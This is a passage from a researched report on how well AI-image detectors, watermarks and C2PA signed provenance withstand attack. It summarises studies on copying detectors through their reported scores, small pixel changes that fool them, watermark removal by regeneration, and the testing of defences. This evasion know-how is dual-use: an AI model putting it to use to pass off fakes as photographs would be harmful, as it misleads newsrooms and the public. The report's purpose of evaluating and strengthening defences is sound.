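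No one has estimated the distance for realistic images under any set of edits, either. Yao checked the theorem numerically on a set of 64 possible images, where two separate calculations of the limit agreed to about 15 decimal places. Estimating the limit from samples, as one would have to with photographs, gave an average error of 0.021 with 250 samples and 0.0045 with 5,000. Even a small colour photograph has far more possible values than anyone could sample, so this method won't work for photographs.

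### Detectors that reveal their scores

A detector can fail long before it reaches the statistical limit, for example when an attacker uses its answers to build a copy. Suppose the copy's scores are within *ε* of the real detector's on every image the attacker could produce, and the attacker's search for the best edit falls short by *α* on average. Yao proves that the edited images then score, on average, within 2*ε* + *α* of what an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could achieve. The error *ε* counts twice because the copy may score the best available image too low and the one the attacker picks too high. If an attacker with full knowledge would average 0.90, one with a copy accurate to 0.01 and a search that loses 0.02 would still average at least 0.86.

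Detectors that apply a small trained layer to features from a public model such as CLIP, as many do, are especially easy to copy. If a detection service reports exact probabilities, anyone can convert each one into a linear equation whose only unknowns are the layer's weights. They can then recover the layer exactly from about as many suitable responses as there are weights. Rounded scores give an approximate copy, and Yao proves a limit on its error.

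Yao tested this on 1,200 captions, each with a real photograph and matching images from two versions of Stable Diffusion. The detector used CLIP features and separated real from generated images with an AUC of 0.887. After about two thousand queries, the attacker's copy of the detector was nearly exact. Every attack succeeded with changes of at most 8 to any pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale, whether it disguised fakes as photographs, made photographs look generated or passed off one generator's work as another's. The altered fakes received an average score of 0.409 for being photographs, higher than the 0.334 for real photographs.

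Retraining the detector raised its accuracy at identifying the source from 52% to 87% and its AUC to 0.982, but it resisted attacks no better. At least 97% of attacks in every direction still succeeded with changes of only two steps. Training on attacked examples weakened some attacks that made changes of two steps, but none that made changes of eight.

The information the service returned to its users had a much larger effect on attack success. In a larger comparison with four generators, Yao varied this information and measured the percentage of attacks that succeeded against three CLIP-based detectors.

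| What the detector returns | Simple trained layer | Two-layer network | Ready-made detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score for every possible source | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One score for "fake" | 91 | 93 | 100 |
| Only the likeliest source | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Only yes or no | 100 | 100 | not tested |
| Yes, no or no verdict | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Hiding the scores did little by itself, because a few hundred yes-or-no answers were enough to attack the simple layer successfully. Yao's earlier counting argument for secret detectors doesn't apply here, because the attacker already has the CLIP features and little remains hidden. Attack success dropped only when the detector could also give no verdict on borderline images. An altered image then has to fall well inside the region that the detector accepts, and the attacker gets less information about where that region begins. Abstention also leaves honest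 users without a verdict on unaltered borderline images.

One kind of attack mostly failed in these experiments, but that doesn't show that abstention makes a detector secure. Against the ready-made detector, the attack's success rate rose from 3% to 9% when the attacker could collect more answers. Yao says that the true robustness of these detectors remains unknown. The experiments used small pixel changes and images from diffusion models, and they included no commercial service. Most of the evidence also concerns CLIP. When Yao aimed the same kind of attack at a detector trained directly on pixels, 45 of 117 fakes passed as real, but none of 122 photographs was labelled fake. Still, a service that displays a precise percentage seems to take a risk it could largely avoid.

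### Why a watermark might not survive every edit

Limits on detectors don't necessarily apply to watermarks, because a watermark's designer can choose how marked and unmarked pictures differ. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality, and weak if it withstands only a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions, even if the detection key is secret and the attacker doesn't know which watermark the company uses.

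The proof assumes that the attacker can judge an output's quality, meaning whether it answers the original prompt as well as the marked one did. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and that a long enough series of them can lead from any good output to any other. These changes define a random walk over the good outputs, and the walk has to "mix", meaning that its position eventually stops depending on where it began.

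In the proof, the attacker starts with the marked output and keeps making small changes, rejecting any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the result is practically a random draw from a distribution that depends on the attacker's method but not on the watermark's secret key. When an output is chosen without regard to the key, the chance that the software finds a mark in it is at most the false positive rate. If that rate is low, the attacker almost always ends up with a good output in which the software finds no mark.

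In the basic version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with probability of about (1 − *p*)/2, where *p* is the false positive rate. At Google's standard of 0.1%, that is nearly 50%. The one half appears because this version assumes mixing only above a middling level of quality. If mixing holds at almost all levels, the probability approaches 1 − *p*, or 99.9%. The number of attempts grows with the mixing time divided by the chance that a random change preserves quality. The theorem does not guarantee a short mixing time, so the attack could in principle take too long to be practical.

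Zhang and colleagues give reasons to accept both assumptions. Recognising a good output should be no harder than producing one, so a model that can produce the output could also judge it. A watermark needs prompts with many good answers, because the company can't mark the only good answer without spoiling it, and the attacker can then move to one of the others. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

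Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions on text in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found reason to doubt them. Language models could tell which of two original texts an edited version came from in all 4,555 comparisons, even after as many as a thousand small edits, so the walks had not mixed. The best automated judge of quality scored 77% against human judgements on a measure that combines missed and false approvals. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, and about 10% of the time when success also required human reviewers to find the quality intact.

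They also question whether an attacker can reach every good output through small changes. Turning one good story into another this way may require passing through versions that make no sense, and an attacker who rejects all bad versions would be stuck. The same could happen with pictures, since a blend halfway between two different street scenes usually looks wrong.

This is good evidence against the theorem's assumptions for text, but weaker evidence that watermarks are safe than it may seem. Mixing is sufficient to remove a watermark but not necessary, because the mark can vanish while the text is still recognisably a version of the original, as happened in about a quarter of the attacks. The study covered only three text watermarks and used ten volunteers as reviewers. Its automated judges are also old by now, and better ones would help the attacker.

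### Limits specific to pictures

Zhang and colleagues also tried their approach on two image watermarks and removed both with slight loss of quality, though they call the results preliminary. Other theorems are based on how image watermarks work. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues proved in 2024 that generative models can remove invisible pixel-level marks. Zhang and colleagues say that proof focuses on marks that are added to a finished picture and change it by no more than a fixed amount. SynthID-Image is broadly of this kind, unlike Tree-Ring, which influences the picture's whole composition.

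*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) proves that subtle watermarks face a trade-off between missed marks and false alarms. For any decoder, the share of marked pictures it misses plus the share of unmarked pictures it wrongly flags is at least 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the two groups as the decoder receives them. A subtle mark changes a picture only slightly, and regeneration brings the marked and unmarked versions closer still. If regeneration reduces TV to 0.3, the two error rates must add up to at least 70%, and the operator can only choose how to divide them. In the same study, regeneration was ineffective against a watermark that changes pictures noticeably. Designers can therefore escape this limit by accepting more visible marks, though services that sell attractive pictures will be reluctant to do so. The paper gives a similar trade-off for detectors.

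### Robust, unforgeable and open to everyone

A newsroom would ideally have a mark that survives ordinary handling, that nobody can forge, and that anyone can check without secret information. Each existing method lacks at least one of these properties. Signed provenance is unforgeable and publicly checkable, but it is easily lost. Watermarks survive sharing but depend on secrets. Even the public checkers from Google and OpenAI rely on secret information, because the companies run them and keep the decoder to themselves.

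*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mark with all three properties can exist if suitable components exist. The publisher computes a soft hash of the picture, signs it with a secret key, and hides the hash and signature in the picture with an ordinary watermark. Anyone can then extract both, verify the signature with the publisher's public key, and check whether the hidden hash matches a fresh hash of the picture. A forger would have to fake the signature or produce a different picture with a matching hash. The mark survives any change that both the watermark and the hash survive.

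"Robust" here means only that the mark survives ordinary handling. An attacker can't forge a mark but can still destroy one. The proof doesn't guarantee that a mark survives deliberate attempts to remove it, so it doesn't conflict with Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

Current components aren't good enough, and the soft hash is the main obstacle. Its software has to be public, so attackers can study it in full, and the researchers broke every model they tested. One of the best models matched altered copies to their originals with an AUC of 0.986. When an attacker could change each pixel value by up to four steps, the AUC fell to 0.057, which means the model usually rated different pictures as more alike than two versions of the same one. Models that performed better on untouched images tended to resist attacks somewhat better, but the correlation was weak.

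Watermarks also have little space for a signature and hash. A standard signature takes at least 512 bits and a more compact type at least 384, not counting the hash. TrustMark holds at most about 200 bits before errors become a serious problem, and SynthID-O carries 136. The watermark could instead hold a reference to a database entry, but then nobody could check a picture while the database was offline. Fairoze and colleagues don't expect limited capacity to prevent such a system from working.

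*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (October 2026) still described the scheme as possible in principle but intractable in practice without more robust hashes. The text watermark in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) is publicly checkable and unforgeable, but an attacker who can edit the text freely can easily remove it. The difficulty of making public detection robust matters more as laws begin to require companies to offer detection tools to the public.

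### Guarantees when damage is limited

Stronger guarantees are possible if the damage stays within a limit. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy so that a reader can recover a message after some bits have flipped, but the redundancy creates patterns that an outsider might notice. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) constructed codes whose output looks like random bits to anyone without the key, while the key holder can still decode it after a constant fraction of the bits has changed. The proof assumes that certain computational problems are hard. The best known is learning parity with noise, which amounts to solving a large system of linear equations when some of the given answers are wrong.

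Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, use such a codeword to choose the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Because the codeword looks random, so does the noise, and no efficient program without the key can tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, even after many queries. The watermark therefore can't reduce quality in any way that an efficient program could measure. But for the key holder, marked and unmarked pictures are far apart, so a watermark can provide the large distance that detection needs without showing outsiders what to imitate.

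To read the mark, the key holder estimates the starting noise, as with Tree-Ring, and decodes the resulting bits. Decoding is guaranteed as long as the recovered codeword differs from the original in no more than *τ* places, where *τ* depends on the code. At 50% errors the recovered bits are no better than random guesses, and *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) proves that robustness ends there. Even before anyone edits the image, estimating the noise typically gets about 10% of its values wrong. If an edit then flips 30% of the values at random, the total error is 34%. As *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains, the mark remains detectable only while the attacker's changes and the estimation errors together stay within what the code tolerates.

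These guarantees are about flipped bits, and no theorem here shows that every edit which flips too many bits also spoils the picture for viewers. Gunn and colleagues rely on experiments for that, in which the attacks available in 2024 failed to remove their watermark without significantly degrading the pictures. Gunn and colleagues could also robustly store 512 bits, enough for a standard signature but not for the soft hash as well. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* also describes an attack designed to raise the error rate to 50%. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, a watermark with this kind of guarantee is weak, because its proof covers a specified class of damage and attackers can use other kinds.

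Watermarks are harder to protect when attackers can query the detector. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* shows that a watermark can withstand such attackers only if its underlying code withstands attackers who query the decoder, which is a more demanding property. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (October 2026) considers attackers who submit images in batches. Because public checkers are now available, designers' proofs need to cover attackers with detector access.

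### Do the assumptions hold for images, video and sound?

The distance theorems hold for every medium because they rely only on the rules of probability. An ideal detector can classify a whole video at least as accurately as any one of its frames, since it could ignore the others, and the same is true of a long recording and a short excerpt from it. The theorems may therefore allow more accurate detection for video than for still images. Whether that remains true after an attack depends on which edits keep a video convincing, and nobody has worked that out. The result about copied detectors also applies to other media. A voice detector that applied a small trained layer to a public speech model and reported exact scores would have the same weakness, though Yao's experiments cover only images.

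The assumption that the attacker can judge quality seems safe for a single item in any medium, because a person forging one photograph or recording can look at it or listen to it. Single forgeries include many of the most harmful cases, such as false evidence in a lawsuit. An attacker needs software to judge quality only when processing thousands of items, and automatic measures of image quality already existed when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023.

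Mixing is much less certain, and none of this work measures it for images, video or sound. A small patch of a photograph can usually change without anyone noticing, so an attacker working on still images should have many acceptable steps. In a video, a change that appears in only one frame looks like flicker, and a change to speech must not disturb the words or the voice. Fewer random changes would therefore pass in video and speech, and the attack would take longer.

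But attackers don't need a random walk if a faster method works. Regeneration changes a whole picture at once, and neural codecs do much the same to speech. The removal experiments with those tools are stronger evidence against image and speech watermarks than the theorem is, because they succeeded and their results don't depend on whether the walk mixes.

Fairoze and colleagues say that their construction extends to audio and video if a robust watermark and a reliable soft hash exist for each, but they tested hashes only on images. The codes are harder to transfer because the key holder has to recover the generator's starting noise with few enough errors. Gunn and colleagues demonstrated this recovery for one kind of image model. A camera has no starting noise, so the photojournalist's newspaper couldn't protect its own pictures this way.

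## Which defences improve robustness, and how should a claim of robustness be tested?

Nobody has measured the theoretical limit on detection for real pictures, so present detectors may fall well short of it. Several defences make detectors harder to fool. Training on attacked images can stop people who reuse known methods, and using more stable image features helps against attacks built on other detectors. But attackers who have the defended detector and design an attack for it have usually beaten it, often because the defence wasn't tested hard enough before it was published.

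### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training picks the detector's weights *θ* to make its average error small. Adversarial training makes the average worst-case error small:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *x*′ of *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) ], with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *ε*.

Here *f* is the detector with weights *θ*, *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct label and *L* measures the error. The attacker may replace *x* with any *x*′ within distance *ε*. The inner maximum is the largest error the attacker can cause, and the developer chooses the weights that minimise it. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the training software approximates it by attacking the current detector, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly. It repeats these two steps many thousands of times.

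If the attack used in training takes ten steps, each round of training needs about eleven passes through the network instead of one. Accuracy on unaltered images usually falls too, and a detector trained only against a weak attack will not resist a stronger one.

In their Microsoft study, Young and colleagues report that training a detector on adversarial images cut the success rate of a black-box attack from 41% to 2%. They expect this training to help against "less sophisticated attacks", a modest claim that is probably fair. The attack failed more often than it succeeded even before the training, and their short account doesn't mention a new attack designed against the retrained detector. They also expect government agencies and organised criminals to be able to undermine every authentication method the study covers.

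Results are much worse when researchers demand protection against every small change. In *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied three versions of adversarial training to four detectors. Most of the retrained detectors were right about half the time or less under attack, and many did little better on unaltered images. For example, an older artefact classifier's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 99.9% to 50.6%. UnivFD, the CLIP-based detector, sometimes kept its accuracy on unaltered images, but in those cases it misclassified almost every attacked image.

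The same kind of network did not collapse when the team trained it to tell dogs from cats. According to the paper, the detector collapses because its internal features stop carrying information about whether an image is real. The outcomes probably differ because the evidence differs in size. A dog's ears are still visible after every pixel value has changed by a few brightness levels, but a generator trace may be no bigger than those changes. A detector that learns to ignore all changes of that size may have to ignore the trace as well.

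### More stable features

Another option is to make the features stable before training the detector. To build RobustCLIP, its developers searched for small changes to images that moved CLIP's features as far as possible, then adjusted CLIP to keep the features close to the originals. Mavali and colleagues replaced the ordinary CLIP in UnivFD with RobustCLIP and repeated their strongest attack, with changes of up to 8 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The figures are AUCs.

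| CLIP version in UnivFD | Not attacked | Attacked | Attacked, then moderate processing | Attacked, then heavy processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.914 | 0.000 | 0.067 | 0.557 |
| Trained for changes of up to 2 levels | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.788 | 0.738 |
| Trained for changes of up to 4 levels | 0.844 | 0.757 | 0.783 | 0.746 |

This is a large gain for a small loss of accuracy on unaltered images, and the defence works even better after an ordinary upload. However, the attack was built using other detectors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later attacked the same defence with full access to the defended network. Under the two strongest attacks, the network classified only 2% to 11% of images correctly, though it withstood a third attack fairly well.

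The second test was harsh, because it allowed changes of 8 levels against features trained to withstand only 2 or 4. But Mavali and colleagues also allowed 8 levels, so the attacker's access to the defended detector probably explains most of the difference in results. RobustCLIP is also public, so if platforms adopted it widely, attackers could build their substitute detectors on it, and much of the protection might disappear.

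### Training on realistic edits

A developer can also replace the search for the worst-case change to an image (the inner maximum) with a short list of edits that people actually make. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (Fatima, Khan and Behzad, 2025) used six families of edits, including recompression, slight warping and removing an image's natural noise before adding artificial grain. For each training image, the software tried three edits and trained the detector on the one that caused the largest error. When checking a picture, the detector averages its scores over three slightly different copies, so an attack tuned to one version of the file is less likely to work.

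The detector's AUC was 1.00 on unaltered images and on all six kinds of edited image. With a single threshold for all of them, accuracy was at least 99.17%. The test used 118 real and 122 fake pictures of faces, with the same families of edits as the training, and included no attack designed against the finished detector. The result is reasonable evidence that the method can handle familiar edits to familiar kinds of fake, but it gives little evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker.

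The sample is also too small to show how often the detector would wrongly flag a real picture. It flagged none of the 118 unaltered real pictures, but a detector with a false positive rate of 2.5% would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

### Looking for signs of an attack

Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose a defence called TRIM that leaves the detector unchanged and looks for signs of an attack in the picture. Successful attacks tend to make the detector's verdict unusually confident or unusually uncertain. If the confidence falls outside a normal range, TRIM reverses the verdict. Otherwise it blurs, crops and possibly flips the picture, runs the detector again, and reverses the original verdict if the two results differ too much. With TRIM, accuracy under attack averaged 92% on one image collection and 84% on another, far higher than with the other defences tested.

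TRIM may not perform this well outside the laboratory. It correctly classified 58% to 99% of images altered by two attacks designed to keep the confidence in the normal range, but neither attack targeted the comparison with the blurred copy. Because TRIM reverses the verdict on images that appear to have been attacked, someone who can make a correctly classified photograph look attacked can also cause TRIM to misclassify it.

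Some of the scores are also suspiciously high. When the team trained the older artefact classifier on one generator and tested it on images from several others, TRIM correctly classified about 54.8% of unaltered images and 100% of images under one of the attacks. An attacker can always leave an image unaltered, so worst-case accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy on unaltered images. Unless the 100% score covers only images that the detector had already classified correctly, the attack made the detector more accurate.

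### Guarantees from random noise

With all these defences, a failed attack doesn't prove that every other attack would fail. Randomised smoothing can prove that no attack would succeed, but only for changes below a certain size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) give any classifier many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added. The smoothed classifier's answer is the one that comes up most often.

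Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the classifier calls a share *p* of the noisy copies synthetic, where *p* is more than one half. The smoothed verdict then stays the same for every change smaller than

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share *p* of a bell curve's area lies to the left. It is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and 1.28 when *p* is 0.9. The size of a change to a picture is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its values, with black as 0 and white as 1.

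Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the classifier that is easiest to fool among those that call a share *p* of the noisy copies synthetic. Its boundary between "real" and "synthetic" is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change. If the change has size *s*, the share of noisy copies that this classifier calls synthetic falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *s*/*σ*), where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. This share stays above one half as long as *s* is less than *R*. Any other classifier with the same *p* does at least as well, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about how the network works.

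The guarantee covers very little for a full-sized picture. With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values. Raising each by one grey level, which nobody would notice, is a change of √786,432 / 255, or about 3.5, eleven times the radius. The certificate would cover a uniform shift of less than a tenth of a grey level, while the attack in the table above could change every value by eight levels.

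More noise gives a larger radius but hides the evidence. Covering the shift of one grey level with *p* still at 0.9 would require a *σ* of about 2.7, so the typical noise would be nearly three times the range from black to white. Using more copies doesn't help much either. Even if a classifier gives the same answer every time, certifying a radius of 4*σ* takes about 100,000 copies, and that radius is only 1.0 when *σ* is 0.25.

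Cohen and colleagues tested smoothing on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 object categories. A smoothed classifier was correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49% of the pictures. At a radius of 3, the best classifier reached 12%, and it classified only 44% of untouched pictures correctly. A smoothed detector might do better, because answering yes or no is easier than choosing among 1,000 categories. But noise should damage the faint traces a detector looks for more than it damages the outline of a dog.

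Certifying one picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card released in 2018. A platform with ten million uploads a day would need nearly 13,000 of those cards. Newer hardware is faster, but the number of noisy copies needed per picture hasn't fallen much. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) still describes smoothing as the leading certification method and puts the usual requirement at tens or hundreds of thousands of copies.

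Regeneration falls outside these certificates because it redraws the texture everywhere, which makes the total change too large. If the values differ from the originals by five grey levels on average, the total change to a 512 × 512 image is at least 17, more than fifty times the radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier, because for any change beyond *R*, some classifier with the same *p* would give a different verdict.

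Researchers have extended smoothing to other measures of size and to geometric changes. A geometric change such as a rotation is easier to cover because one number, the angle, describes it, whereas no short list of numbers describes all the pictures another model might produce of the same street.

A certificate also doesn't show that the verdict is right. If the detector mistakes a fake for a photograph, smoothing can certify that wrong verdict as easily as a correct one.

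### What a convincing test includes

A test of robustness has to begin by specifying the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, because without them no experiment could prove the claim wrong. Nobody can check a vendor's claim that a product is "robust" unless the vendor says what it is robust to.

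Carlini and colleagues also recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. The developer may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. SPRINT's secret pixel positions might be easy enough to replace, though its networks would have to be retrained. Nobody has tested whether an attacker could work out the positions by querying the system. A watermark key is harder to replace, because pictures already in circulation carry the old mark.

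The most important requirement for testing a claim of robustness is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Random trials cannot replace it because they can easily miss rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no published defences had faced an adaptive attack in 2017, but nearly all had by 2020. The team chose thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and circumvented every one with existing tools, and most gave no protection at all.

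The developers of those defences had often tested them with an attack that had broken a different defence. One defence deliberately scrambled the information that attacks usually use, so the usual attacks failed even though the classifier was still vulnerable. Others added a component to adversarial training and were less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate this kind of testing, because each defence needs an attack designed for it.

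AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks that many researchers run on new defences, succeeded 52% of the time against a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" on a dataset of small images. An adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that particular defence, succeeded more than 85% of the time, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). Adaptive tests can also contain bugs. In the paper's example, a multi-stage attack could exceed the permitted change several times over, which would make a defence look weaker than it is.

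When a test uses several attacks, it should count a picture as safe only if all of them fail on it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. Suppose one attack fools the detector on half the pictures and a second attack fools it on the other half. A developer who reports the attacks separately can claim 50% accuracy under each, although an attacker who tries both will succeed on every picture.

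The test also needs a fixed, low false positive rate and enough authentic pictures to measure it. If the true rate is 0.1%, a sample of 100 authentic pictures will usually contain no false positives. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 authentic pictures with no false positives.

Evaluators should attack authentic pictures as well as fakes, and report the results separately. In Mavali and colleagues' test of HIVE, accuracy on fakes fell from 96% to 84% under attack, while accuracy on real photographs fell from 99% to 52%. Attacking only the fakes would have made HIVE look fairly robust and missed the danger that a photojournalist's real pictures could be labelled fake.

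A robustness test needs to include images from generators outside the detector's training set, because a detector can work very well on one model and fail on its successor. The artefact detector Corvi had a perfect AUC on Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had supplied its training images, but an AUC of 0.523, close to chance, on Stable Diffusion 2. A test that uses only familiar generators can't show whether the defence will work on images from newer ones.

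A robustness test should apply platform processing after the attack and allow the attacker to plan for it. Varying the image size while computing the changes probably helped Mavali and colleagues' strongest attack survive an ordinary upload.

Finally, a test should measure how much the attack damages the picture. Eddoubi and colleagues measured the structural similarity between original and attacked pictures, where 1 means identical, and found 0.85 for the weakest attack in the RAID benchmark and 0.47 for the strongest. Fooling a detector with the strongest attack proves less, because someone might notice the damage. But real attackers don't have to limit the damage, and many fakes already circulate as poor screenshots. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement, not as proof of security.

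The table applies these requirements to three of the defences.

| What the test needs | RobustCLIP in UnivFD | Detector by Fatima and colleagues | TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attacker | Black-box, up to 8 levels per value | Someone using six kinds of edit | Mostly full knowledge of the detector, up to 8 levels |
| Attack designed for the defence | Only in the later test, which largely defeated it | No | Only for its confidence check |
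| Low, fixed false positive rate | No, AUC | Too few photographs | No, overall accuracy |
| Unfamiliar generators | Yes | No | Yes, with poor accuracy on unaltered images |
| Platform processing | Simulated | Simulated | Compression and blur |
| Authentic pictures attacked | Yes, but combined with fakes in one score | Edited, with errors listed separately | Yes, but combined with fakes in one score |

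None of the three meets every requirement. A platform could still reasonably adopt RobustCLIP to make attacks harder, especially if it also limits what its detector reveals, but it couldn't tell a court that the detector withstands attack.

A buyer without a research team can at least run the RAID benchmark, which takes less than an hour per detector, and reject products that fail. For high-stakes uses, someone independent of the vendor should attack the actual product. The results go out of date whenever the vendor changes the defence, because an attacker will adapt to the new version. Young and colleagues recommend regular attacks by a team hired to break the system, and benchmarks that keep changing. They also point out that people trust a detector more as it improves, so the fakes it still misses can do the most damage.

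## Do signed provenance records avoid the problem?

Detectors depend on traces that attackers can change. Signed provenance instead uses cryptography to let an editor check that a file is exactly the one a particular camera or program signed, and this check works equally well however realistic fakes become. But most pictures still have no signed record, platforms often remove existing records, and a valid record can contain a false statement.

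### One manifest, from capture to validation

Suppose the photojournalist at the demonstration uses a camera that supports C2PA. When she takes the picture, the camera's software begins a manifest with a set of statements called assertions. In an example from C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a photograph's assertions include details of the camera, a thumbnail and cryptographic hashes that tie the manifest to the file.

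A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, often 256 bits. The same file always produces the same number, but unlike a soft hash, a cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes even slightly. When the camera hashes the file, it leaves out the part that will hold the manifest, because a manifest can't contain a hash of itself.

The camera then lists the assertions, with a hash of each, in a record called the claim. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera:

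*s* = Sign(private key, claim).

Anyone who has the matching public key can compute

Verify(public key, claim, *s*),

which gives "yes" only if someone with the private key signed exactly this claim. Knowing the public key doesn't help anyone work out the private one.

A forger could still create a new pair of keys and claim they belong to a Leica camera. Certificates are meant to prevent this. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular product. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts. The official list dates from version 2.0 of the standard, in January 2024. Any authority that meets the published requirements can now join, according to C2PA (2025).

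When an editor opens the picture, validation software runs the checks that Young and colleagues describe. It looks for a signed manifest, verifies the signature, confirms that the certificate leads back to the trust list, and compares a fresh hash of the file with the one in the manifest. Certificates expire, so the manifest can also include a trusted time-stamp showing that it was signed while the certificate was valid, and the photograph can then still pass the check many years later.

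If the picture desk crops the photograph, the editing program adds a second manifest that refers to the camera's and contains a hash of the cropped file. Nobody can check the camera's hash against the cropped file, because some of the original pixels are gone. A reader therefore has to trust that the editing program checked the original and described the edits correctly.

### Why one changed pixel breaks the match

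Suppose a forger brightens a single pixel by one level. The file now has a different hash and no longer matches the manifest. The forger can write the new hash into the assertion, but then the assertion doesn't match the hash recorded for it in the claim. Correcting the claim invalidates the signature, and producing a new one requires the private key. The forger could also search for an altered picture that has the old hash, but with a 256-bit hash, each attempt has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of success.

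A detector must fail once edited fakes are statistically identical to photographs, but a signature check would work as before, because it compares numbers without estimating anything about how the image was made. The check's security depends on the hash and signature methods. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, points out that internet banking has long relied on the same technology. Early versions of the C2PA standard had weaknesses, which IPTC says later versions have addressed, for example by requiring secure time-stamps.

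Harmless changes break the match too, so IPTC advises publishers to sign every size of image that their websites generate.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since someone signed it. It doesn't show that the signed statements are true, and C2PA's specification deliberately leaves that judgment to people. For example, a photographer could photograph a staged scene, add a false caption and sign both.

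The signature doesn't show who had the picture first, either, because someone with access to signing software can remove an existing manifest and add a new one. It usually doesn't identify a person. IPTC explains that, under the current rules, only approved hardware and software can sign a manifest, and a newspaper adds its name in a separate statement signed with its own certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose. Being on the list confirms that an organisation publishes journalism but isn't a measure of its quality.

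Someone may also have misused the key. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who steals a certificate from a device and uses it to sign an AI-generated picture as a camera photograph. Validation software can catch this if someone has reported the theft and the software's trust list is up to date.

An attacker may be able to get a fake signed without stealing the camera's key, by photographing a good screen that displays it. The camera correctly records that it took a picture at a certain time, so every signed statement is true even though the scene in the picture never happened. Better key protection can't fix this, because the deception takes place in front of the lens. The editor has to look for reflections or a pixel pattern from the screen, ask for the frames taken before and after, or find another witness.

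### Signing in the cloud, on phones, in cameras and on PCs

How far an editor can rely on the signed statements depends largely on the machine that signed them. The Microsoft study by Young and colleagues compares the options for signing.

| Where signing happens | Main protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | Many layers of security, run by administrators with a reason to protect the service | Users have to trust the operator |
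| Phone | Android and iOS isolate the signing app from other apps and from the owner, and can prove that nobody has modified it | Protection fails if someone breaks the phone's own security |
| High-end camera | May have a secure chip | Protection varies between models |
| Basic camera | Usually little | The owner has the device and unlimited time |
| PC | A chip can stop anyone from copying the key | The owner can alter the signing program or get another program to use the key |

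PCs are the hardest case because their owners normally have administrator rights and can change any program on them. Young and colleagues think developers would have to redesign most applications to make signing on a PC secure. They conclude that nobody can have high confidence in records from conventional offline devices. They also conclude that cameras and recorders need secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware that the rest of the device can't tamper with.

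This ranking is awkward for news photography. The safest place to sign is a data centre, which is where AI services make their pictures. A service that generates and signs a picture can record exactly how it was made. A photograph is taken on a device that its user controls, and sending it to the cloud for signing wouldn't help much, because the cloud service could record only that it had received a file. For now, signed provenance is therefore better at proving that a picture is synthetic than at proving that one is authentic. Microsoft helped found C2PA and sells cloud services, so it has an interest in this comparison, but the argument about who controls the device seems sound.

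Young and colleagues also expect poorly protected devices to produce misleading records, including some that mark authentic media as synthetic. They worry that these records would damage the reputation of well-protected signatures too.

### Security levels and who checks them

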